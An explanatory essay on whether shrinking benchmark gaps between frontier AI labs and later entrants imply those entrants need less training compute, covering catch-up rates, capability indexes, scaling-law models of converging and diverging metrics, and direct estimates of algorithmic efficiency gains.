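# Do Narrowing Benchmark Gaps Predict How Much Compute Later AI Developers Will Need?

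## Score gaps, time gaps and compute gaps

Researchers compare AI models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Models that appear later, or cost less to build, often score close to the leading ones. Some observers conflate three quantities when they infer from this that future developers will need far less computing power to catch up. The score gap is the difference between two models' results on a benchmark, in percentage or index points. The time gap, or lag, is the time between a frontier model (one among the most capable at its release) first reaching a score and a later entrant reaching it. A later entrant is a developer pursuing a capability that another developer already has. The compute gap is the frontier developer's training compute divided by the later entrant's.

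A case from July 2026 shows how easily score gaps, time gaps and compute gaps can be confused. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, an average over several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 60 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 59. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

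The three-point gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 does not show how much compute the next developer will need to reach 60, because the index measures only how well models do their tasks. Models with almost the same score can differ enormously in size. In August, Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 52, one point behind a model with 753 billion and another with 1.7 trillion. Size is also only one of the factors that determine how much compute a model needs.

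### What counts as compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. By convention it covers the final training run only. Outsiders usually estimate it with a simple product:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, so each trillion tokens of training would take about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same formula, a small model can take as much compute to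 train as one ten times its size if it is trained on ten times the text. The estimate leaves out the experiments before the final run. It also undercounts reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at tasks and learns from the results.

Compute is worth counting because of scaling laws. When developers enlarge a model and its training data together, its error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant fraction of the error that training can still remove. Better methods and data shift the curve, so the same compute yields a lower error. Effective compute combines both effects by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains from better methods and data since a reference date. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective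 compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### A fixed target and a moving one

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments will remain able to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. If a lab needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a given capability, an entrant a year later would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lowest rate and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the highest.

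By then, the leading lab will probably have moved on, and it can apply the same improved methods with more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, states that efficiency gains help a lab with little compute to compete only if they help it much more than they help rivals with more compute. If a new method makes everyone three times as efficient, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. An entrant may therefore reach last year's frontier with a small fraction of the compute used last year, yet need about as much compute as the leader to match this year's frontier. A forecast that an entrant will "catch up" could mean either unless it specifies the target.

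### Three kinds of efficient model

An efficient model reaches a given score with less training compute, or at a lower running cost, than the first model to reach that score. Models can be efficient in quite different ways.

Leading labs sell small models alongside their large ones. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 in July and cost roughly 80% less per task than Sol. The cost of running a model need not track the compute used to train it. Labs often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a stronger model, and this can sacrifice little performance. Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. But the lab has to train the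 stronger model first, and the compute for the small model's final training run does not include that earlier training.

Kimi K3 comes from one of the labs that have less compute and release their weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Such labs can copy published methods and train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets them come close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The saving varies greatly between tests. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the apparent saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Labs that copy still need compute for research, and the Chinese labs MiniMax and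 Zhipu AI use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs.

A company developing its first model has no larger model of its own to distil and no records of its own failed experiments. It can start from open-weight models and published papers, but it still has to build its own data pipelines and reinforcement learning environments. The six labs above 50 points in July all had earlier models to build on, so their results are weak evidence of what a new developer would have to spend, and the price of a small model from OpenAI is even weaker evidence.

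### How the two main indexes work

Comparing models across many benchmarks requires some way of combining the scores. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together on one scale, which allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI with this formula:

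expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21. The table shows Epoch AI's expected scores for models with abilities of 140 and 150, along with scores calculated using the same formula for two much stronger models.

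| Benchmark | Ability 140 | Ability 150 | Ability 165 | Ability 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 39% | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 72% | 98% | 99.8% |

The models in each pair are ten points of ability apart. On ARC-AGI, this difference produces a score gap of 47 percentage points between the two weaker models and less than two between the two stronger ones. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, have no ceiling and remove this compression. Under the formula, ten points of ability always add 2.1 to a model's log-odds on ARC-AGI.

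The ability in this formula is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the scores it has collected, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index has no maximum, and a model's value can shift slightly when new results for other models come in. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For simplicity, they assumed that a single number can represent a model's ability, though they acknowledged that this is not really true. The assumption sometimes fails. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

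The method uses no information about training compute or release dates, so a trend in ECI over time cannot be an artefact of having assumed one. However, converting an ECI gap into a compute ratio requires separate data on the models' training compute.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of benchmark scores between 0 and 100. In version 4.1, on which Kimi K3 scored 57, Artificial Analysis (2026) weighted GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, at 20%; Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, at 16%; and eight other components at smaller percentages. A three-point lead on the index could come from three extra points on every component or from fifteen extra points on GDPval-AA alone.

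The company also changes which tests it includes as models improve. It dropped one test from version 4.1 because it was saturated, meaning the best models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, as nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Revisions like these change a model's score even when the model stays the same. On version 4.3, Kimi K3 scored 44 points and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. By December, Kimi K3's successor trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The two figures rest on different sets of tests, so they don't show that the gap has roughly quadrupled since July.

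### Looking back and looking forward

A lag can be measured backward or forward. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. This is a forecast, and it is uncertain because the follower's future compute, staff and methods are uncertain. People who quote a lag in months usually mean the backward-looking one.

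In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both backward-looking and forward-looking lags for Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, the backward-looking lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months measured against the nearest American releases and 2.9 months measured between fitted trend lines. On ECI, the corresponding lags were 4.4 to 5.3 months and 6.1 months. The ECI figures are provisional because scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's score (155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2) from the first few results. In the forward-looking estimate, the Chinese trend line would reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. The estimated lag therefore ranged from 1.2 to 11 months, depending on the index and on whether it was measured backward or forward.

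Longer records of the time gap are steadier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. One technology executive told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all", a forecast that only extrapolates from past measurements.

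Score gaps do not convert into months at a constant rate, because the frontier advances in jumps and a single strong release can open a wide gap quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. It also finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months rather than four.

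Converting months into compute also requires assuming a catch-up rate, the factor r by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. An entrant that arrives L years late then needs the original compute divided by r^L. A four-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 1.4 if r is 3 and 3.9 if r is 60. For a seven-month lag, the ratios are 1.9 and 10.9.

At a constant catch-up rate, a shorter lag means a smaller compute saving, because the entrant has had less time to benefit from better methods. A shrinking lag therefore suggests that catching up takes less compute only if the catch-up rate itself has risen, for instance through distillation. The lag might equally be shrinking because followers are using more compute.

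### Who relies on compute forecasts

A lab's lead is worth less to investors if rivals can reproduce its models cheaply. In NDTV's report, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena benchmark, suggested that Kimi K3 could force investors to rethink their assumptions if businesses came to prefer free models to expensive proprietary ones. The cost of the final training run is too narrow a measure for investors, because an entrant also has to pay for its experiments.

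Export controls on advanced chips limit a rival's compute, so their designers need to know how far a compute disadvantage sets a follower back as the frontier advances. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much over two or three years, partly because of the controls. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that the model's preliminary ECI fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, though some had seen the model as evidence against Epoch's view. If the preliminary score holds up, the launch gives little reason to revise an earlier estimate of the controls' effect.

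Regulators who set training-compute thresholds face the fixed-target version of the problem. Barnett considers an international regime that would prohibit training runs above a certain size, on the assumption that smaller runs do not produce dangerous models. A dangerous capability that needs exactly the threshold amount of compute today will need a ninth of that amount in two years at a catch-up rate of 3, and less than a three-thousandth at a rate of 60. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters of chips. Barnett expects this to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train such a model.

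## What scaling theory says about a shrinking gap

The earlier conversion from months to compute compares a later entrant's training run with the run that first reached the same capability. By the time the entrant finishes, the frontier developer has usually completed a larger run. Comparing the two developers' training compute at the same date also requires G, the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year.

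### From months to a compute ratio

Suppose an entrant trails the frontier by L years, so that its newest model matches the frontier model of L years ago. The frontier developer trained that older model with less compute than it uses today, by a factor of G^L. Since then, better methods have cut the compute needed for the same capability by another factor of r^L, where r is the catch-up rate. The frontier developer's current compute divided by the entrant's is the product of the two:

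compute ratio = (G × r)^L

According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If G is 4 and r is 3, a six-month lag implies a compute ratio of about 3.5, and a three-month lag implies a ratio of about 1.9.

A shrinking lag can mean either that entrants are using relatively more compute or that catching up now takes less compute. Suppose the lag falls from six months to three. If G and r have not changed, the ratio has dropped from 3.5 to 1.9. If the ratio is still 3.5, then (4 × r)^0.25 must equal 3.5, so r must have risen from 3 to 36. The increase is this large because the lag is an exponent, so halving it while the ratio stays the same means squaring G × r, from 12 to 144. A combination of the two changes, such as a rise in r to 10 and a fall in the ratio to 2.5, would also produce a three-month lag. Telling these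 cases apart requires a record of the entrant's compute or a separate measurement of r.

Current estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives about 20, with an interval from 2 to 200. The most recent value of G, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is 5. With that value, the seven-month average lag of Chinese models corresponds to a compute ratio of about 4 if r is 2, 10 if r is 10, and 25 if r is 50. Epoch AI describes Chinese and open-model labs as having roughly a tenth of the frontier labs' compute, which matches the middle value. The match is only weak support, because Epoch AI's figure refers to the labs' total compute, while the formula applies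 to their training runs.

The lag also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If G fell from 4 to 2 while r stayed at 3, an entrant with a compute ratio of 3.5 would trail by about eight months instead of six, with no change in its relative spending or methods. Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a lab can rent chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

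Even if its lag stays constant, an entrant needs more and more compute. If G, r and L all stay the same, so does the compute ratio, and the entrant's compute has to grow as fast as the frontier developer's. When the frontier run is 10²⁶ FLOP, an entrant six months behind uses about 2.9 × 10²⁵. Two years later the frontier run is 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the entrant, still six months behind, needs 4.6 × 10²⁶, sixteen times as much. A higher catch-up rate would lower both of the entrant's figures, but its compute would still grow sixteenfold. The United States and China may have roughly followed this pattern of a constant lag and a constant compute ratio. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much and that this is why the capability gap has held steady, though the gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat.

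### Wider access and a higher frontier

The formula doesn't include scores, so the same compute ratio can correspond to a wide or a narrow score gap, depending on how efficiency gains affect the leaders.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys higher performance than before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) drew the same distinction earlier for training data. On a graph of performance against investment, a single movement of the curve shows both effects, the access effect as a shift to the left and the performance effect as a shift upward.

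Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who reach each new capability in that order. They first assume that each spends a constant sum and benefits equally from new methods, and the large investor stays ahead. The lead widens when they relax those assumptions, because large investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods to themselves.

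Later developers can catch up with the leaders when performance has a ceiling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This fall in cost is the access effect, and it continues whatever the leaders do. But a leader already close to 100% can gain almost nothing from the same improvements. Software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so anyone who entered that field later could match the pioneers' accuracy. Usefulness can also have a ceiling. If a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed list of commands, recognising rare words better doesn't make it more useful.

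Near a ceiling, the score gap shrinks even if every developer's budget stays the same. Pilz and colleagues add that steeply diminishing returns can have a similar effect when there is no obvious ceiling. Their model is conceptual and does not specify the shape of the curve, so it can't be used to predict when or how fast the gap would shrink.

### A loss gap that closes while the compute ratio grows

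Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, supply the missing curve. They use a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The lower the probability a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher its loss:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 30%.

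The researchers compare two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer spends the same amount every year, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold.

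These rates come from historical records. The spending rate of 3.57 is the fivefold annual growth in training compute divided by the hardware gain. The 2.8 is based on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The hardware and spending rates have held up well. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold.

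After t years the difference between the two developers' losses is

loss gap = 1070 × (3.9^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)

Both terms shrink towards zero. The frontier developer's shrinks faster, so at first the gap opens. Later the frontier developer has little avoidable loss left to remove while the meek developer still has plenty, and the gap closes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment at which it is widest:

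peak time = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln g_i)

Here g_h, g_a and g_i are the growth factors for hardware, methods and investment, and α is the exponent, 0.155. With the values above, the peak comes after about 3.3 years. The table applies these formulas. The lags come from the compute ratio formula with G = 5 and r = 2.8.

| Years since equal budgets | Loss gap | Compute ratio | Lag |
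|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 67 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 0.18 | 580 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 340,000 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 110 billion | 9.6 years |

After the peak the loss gap falls year after year, while the compute ratio and the lag keep rising. The meek developer travels the same path as the frontier developer at about half the speed, so it falls almost six months further behind every year. It nonetheless looks closer and closer if one measures only the loss. (The last row is where the mathematics leads and should not be read as a prediction: by then the frontier developer would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single run.)

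Gundlach and colleagues also tried stopping the growth in frontier spending after five years and found that it made little difference to the loss gap. By their formula, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09, although the compute ratio would be 580 instead of 340,000. A small loss gap is therefore a very poor guide to the compute ratio behind it. It is an equally poor guide to how much compute it would take to close the gap. If frontier spending kept growing, the meek developer could close half the year-ten gap with about 38 times its compute, but would need 340,000 times its compute to close all of it.

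The timing of the peak is less certain than its existence. With an older scaling law that has an exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks about ten years after the chosen budget was state of the art. The calendar date of the peak therefore also depends on the budget. A budget of $1,000 was state of the art in about 2017. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, and for budgets of that size the gap in the model is widest in the early to mid 2020s.

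Loss doesn't directly measure what users care about, so Gundlach and colleagues also expressed the result in other ways. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On that curve, the frontier developer's advantage is small at first, then large, then small again. The advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which model predicts it better, allowing a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220 in year twenty. On specialised text the observer would need fewer, because models with similar average loss can differ greatly on rare but important material.

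Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among commercial models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, rapidly approached the best score overall. But that comparison holds running cost fixed, and running cost has fallen faster than training cost. The researchers assume a ninefold fall each year. They estimate that a user who can afford to run a model ten times larger benefits from a hundred times more training compute, which another company has paid for. When they used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared constant or widening, and they called the data inconclusive.

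MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief for general readers, presents the theory as a reason low-budget models could soon match high-budget ones. That is true only of loss and of scores that level off. If a company wanted to reproduce the current frontier model in year ten, having a loss only 0.09 higher would not reduce the compute it needed.

### Which measures converge

Much of this depends on the choice of loss as the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper whose authors include all three of those behind the meek models argument, ask which other measures behave in the same way. They consider any measure P that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and the other's by a larger factor b, both starting from C₀. They call P a "meek" metric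 if, for every such pair of growth rates and every starting point,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

They call every other measure "mighty". On a mighty metric the gap may widen for ever or merely settle at some constant size.

Every measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same bound and the difference between them must shrink towards zero. This holds however much more compute one developer has. Any test marked out of 100 will therefore show convergence eventually, as long as the weaker developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

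For measures without a bound, the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. To see why, take the logarithm of each developer's compute, which gives t × log b + log C₀ for the frontier developer and t × log a + log C₀ for the other. The difference between these two numbers keeps growing, but their ratio settles down to log b / log a. With the growth rates in the paper, that is about 1.8. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, here about 0.6. On a log log scale, the two developers therefore end up a fixed distance apart. The gap on any measure is roughly this distance multiplied by the measure's slope on the same scale, so it disappears only if the slope falls to zero. (The theorem also requires that the slope eventually stops switching between rising and falling.)

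If a measure grows exactly as fast as log log C, the gap eventually becomes constant. If it grows in proportion to log C, the gap widens by the same amount every year, and if it grows as a power of C, the gap widens exponentially. A measure needs very little growth to keep the gap from shrinking, because a millionfold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, adds only 0.26 to log log C. Fogelson and colleagues found that the measures in the literature are mostly either bounded or power laws, so in practice whether the gap shrinks usually depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

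In the work that produced the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues modelled ability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. If that model is right and the slope is stable, a gap of five points corresponds to the same ratio of effective compute in any year. A shrinking gap on this index, unlike a shrinking gap in percentage points, would then be evidence that the ratio is shrinking.

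### Pairs of measures that disagree

Many bounded measures have a close relative without a bound, and the two can point in opposite directions for the same pair of models.

Suppose a model must get all T tokens of an answer right. Fogelson and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the tokens are independent, so the chance of a correct answer is e^(−loss × T), counting only the avoidable part of the loss. When errors are rare, the error rate is close to loss × T, so it falls as the same power of compute as the loss. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, whether from 4% to 2%, which adds two points to the score, or from 2% to 1%, which adds one. Accuracy scores converge because they can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in a model's reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and on that measure the frontier developer's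 lead grows steadily.

**Win rate and playing strength.** In a common model of competitive games, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' combined strength. Researchers have found that in board games such as Hex and Connect Four, strength grows as a power of training compute. Suppose one program is a thousand times as strong as a human opponent and another is ten thousand times as strong. They would beat the human in 99.90% and 99.99% of games, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the stronger program would win about 91% of its games against the weaker one. In chess, an engine running on a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, so games against people no longer show how much compute an engine has.

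**Success on fixed tasks and task length.** The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured in human working time. If each step of a task fails with a small probability ε, the longest task a model can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on each step by less than one percentage point but lengthens the feasible task from about 69 steps to about 690. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models had both grown exponentially, at almost the same rate. In their theory, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

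Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this last pair with METR's data. In their example, a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer start from the same point at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier developer's time horizon doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The results in the table are calculated from the constants in their paper, which describes its curves as stylised estimates.

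| Years after GPT-4 | One-hour tasks: frontier | One-hour tasks: fixed budget | Time horizon: frontier | Time horizon: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 99.97% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

Between years five and ten, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks from 27 points to less than 3. Over the same period, the frontier developer's time horizon grows from about 15 times the fixed-budget developer's to more than 200 times. Someone who saw only the first two columns of results could easily conclude that the fixed-budget developer had nearly caught up.

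The right measure depends on what a model is used for. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch of work. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can finish. The first engineer will gradually stop noticing a difference between cheap and expensive models, but the second will continue to notice one.

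The same choice matters for export controls. If a capability is bounded, chip controls can only delay a rival whose hardware and methods keep improving. They can preserve a lasting gap where further gains always matter. Some dangerous capabilities resemble the bounded case because most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Others, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, have no obvious limit.

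### Conditions on the result

The theorems describe the long run. On a meek metric, any gap that opens from an equal start has to widen before it closes, but the paper doesn't say when it will start to narrow. That date also depends on how difficult the test is. With the constants behind the table above, the gap on one-hour tasks is widest in late 2026, at about 34 points, and the gap on four-hour tasks is widest around the start of 2028, at about 47 points. For more than a year between those dates, developers would be converging on the easier benchmark and moving apart on the harder one, even though the compute behind both results would be the same.

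Fogelson and colleagues assume that frontier compute keeps growing exponentially. They prove that metrics would divide into meek and mighty in the same way if both developers' compute grew only as a power of time, although convergence would take longer. If revenue stopped justifying larger runs, the ratio of the leaders' compute to entrants' might shrink. The gap would then be closing for a different reason, and entrants really would need less compute relative to the leaders.

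The theorems do not cover rewards that go only to the leading developer, because these depend on several developers' performance at once. For example, a government contract for the best model goes to the frontier developer even if its lead is tiny. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about trading and litigation, where a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal.

Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by assuming that all models approach the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data let developers change the target, and models trained that way can learn skills that do not appear in human writing. The researchers are unsure whether their model of convergence holds in such cases. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress at the frontier, so this uncertainty seriously limits how well the 3.3-year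 figure can be applied to current models.

Both papers also assume that every developer benefits equally from better methods. But frontier labs keep some of their methods secret, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. Fogelson and colleagues reply that secrecy slows convergence on bounded measures without preventing it, so long as some progress is shared. That reply defends the theorem, but it doesn't help forecast how much compute an entrant will need over the next few years, because the entrant's r might be far below the industry-wide rate.

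Methods may also help large training runs more than small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concluded from experiments. In the straight-line model that Ho and colleagues use, a new method can either shift the line relating ability to log compute or make it steeper. A shift saves every developer the same proportion of its compute, while a steeper line saves a larger proportion at large scale. If the line gets steeper, a single value of r measured on frontier-sized runs would exaggerate how much compute a small entrant can save.

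*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this idea to its extreme, with a model in which better methods raise capability only while a developer has enough compute to exploit them. A developer that stopped adding compute would eventually stop improving, however many new methods its rivals published. If it spent a fixed budget each year on chips that got cheaper at Gundlach and colleagues' rate, its effective compute would still grow, but only about twofold a year instead of 3.9-fold. Its scores on bounded tests would still converge with the frontier's, but much later.

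## How much less compute later models needed for the same score

The formula linking a lag to a compute ratio requires a value for the catch-up rate r. Researchers cannot derive this value from theory, so they have to measure it from existing models.

### The direct method

One way of measuring r needs very little theory. Choose a score on a benchmark or index. Go through the models that reached it, in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the models before it. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, then

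r = 10^s

and the compute needed for that score halves every 3.6/s months. A line that falls by half a power of ten a year gives a catch-up rate of about 3, and a line that falls by 1.3 powers of ten gives 20.

Aaron Scher, a technical governance researcher at MIRI, used this method in December 2025 to reach the institute's estimate that the compute needed for the same score falls about 20-fold a year. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and scores from an older version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks. Scores on that version are not comparable with Kimi K3's 57 points on the newer one. His main analysis covers 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025 whose compute Epoch AI had estimated with reasonable confidence. He repeated the steps at five-point intervals on the index.

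The table converts the slopes into yearly factors. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates found by removing one model at a time and rebuilding the line.

| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Catch-up rate | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16 | 9 – 22 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70 | 1.2 – 10 million |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11 | 8 – 13 |
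| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9 | 8 – 33 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210 | 50 – 320 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17 | 14 – 26 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26 | 21 – 9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16 | 9 – 17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300 – 210,000 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | – |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11 | – |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | – |

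The median of these rates is 16, and Scher's weighted mean of the slopes gives 57. Higher scores get more weight because they matter more and because the data contain few early weak models. For example, GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, although smaller models had certainly passed 5 before it. But scores of 50 and above get no weight, because the line for each joins only two models released less than two months apart.

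The weighted mean is much higher than the median mainly because of the line at 45. Without that line, the weighted mean would be about 25. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. It is well below the 60 in the post's title because it also takes earlier research into account.

The annual rate calculated from a short line is extremely sensitive to small differences in compute. At a score of 60, the earlier of the two models used about 1.3 times as much compute as the later one, which was released eight weeks afterward. Over a year, that rate of change would amount to a factor of 6. If the earlier model had used 1.6 times as much compute as the later one, the annual factor would have been 23.

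Scher concluded from the removal test that outliers do not drive the result, since the lowest rates mostly stay high. The test does support a rate well above 3. Removing any single model leaves every rate at about 8 or higher, except on the three-model line at a score of 10. But removing one model can push the rate at a score of 35 or 40 into the thousands, so the test doesn't help much in choosing between a rate of 10 and one of 60. The twelve lines are also far from independent, because a model counts at every level up to its own score and the lines for scores from 30 to 50 all end on the same day in September 2025.

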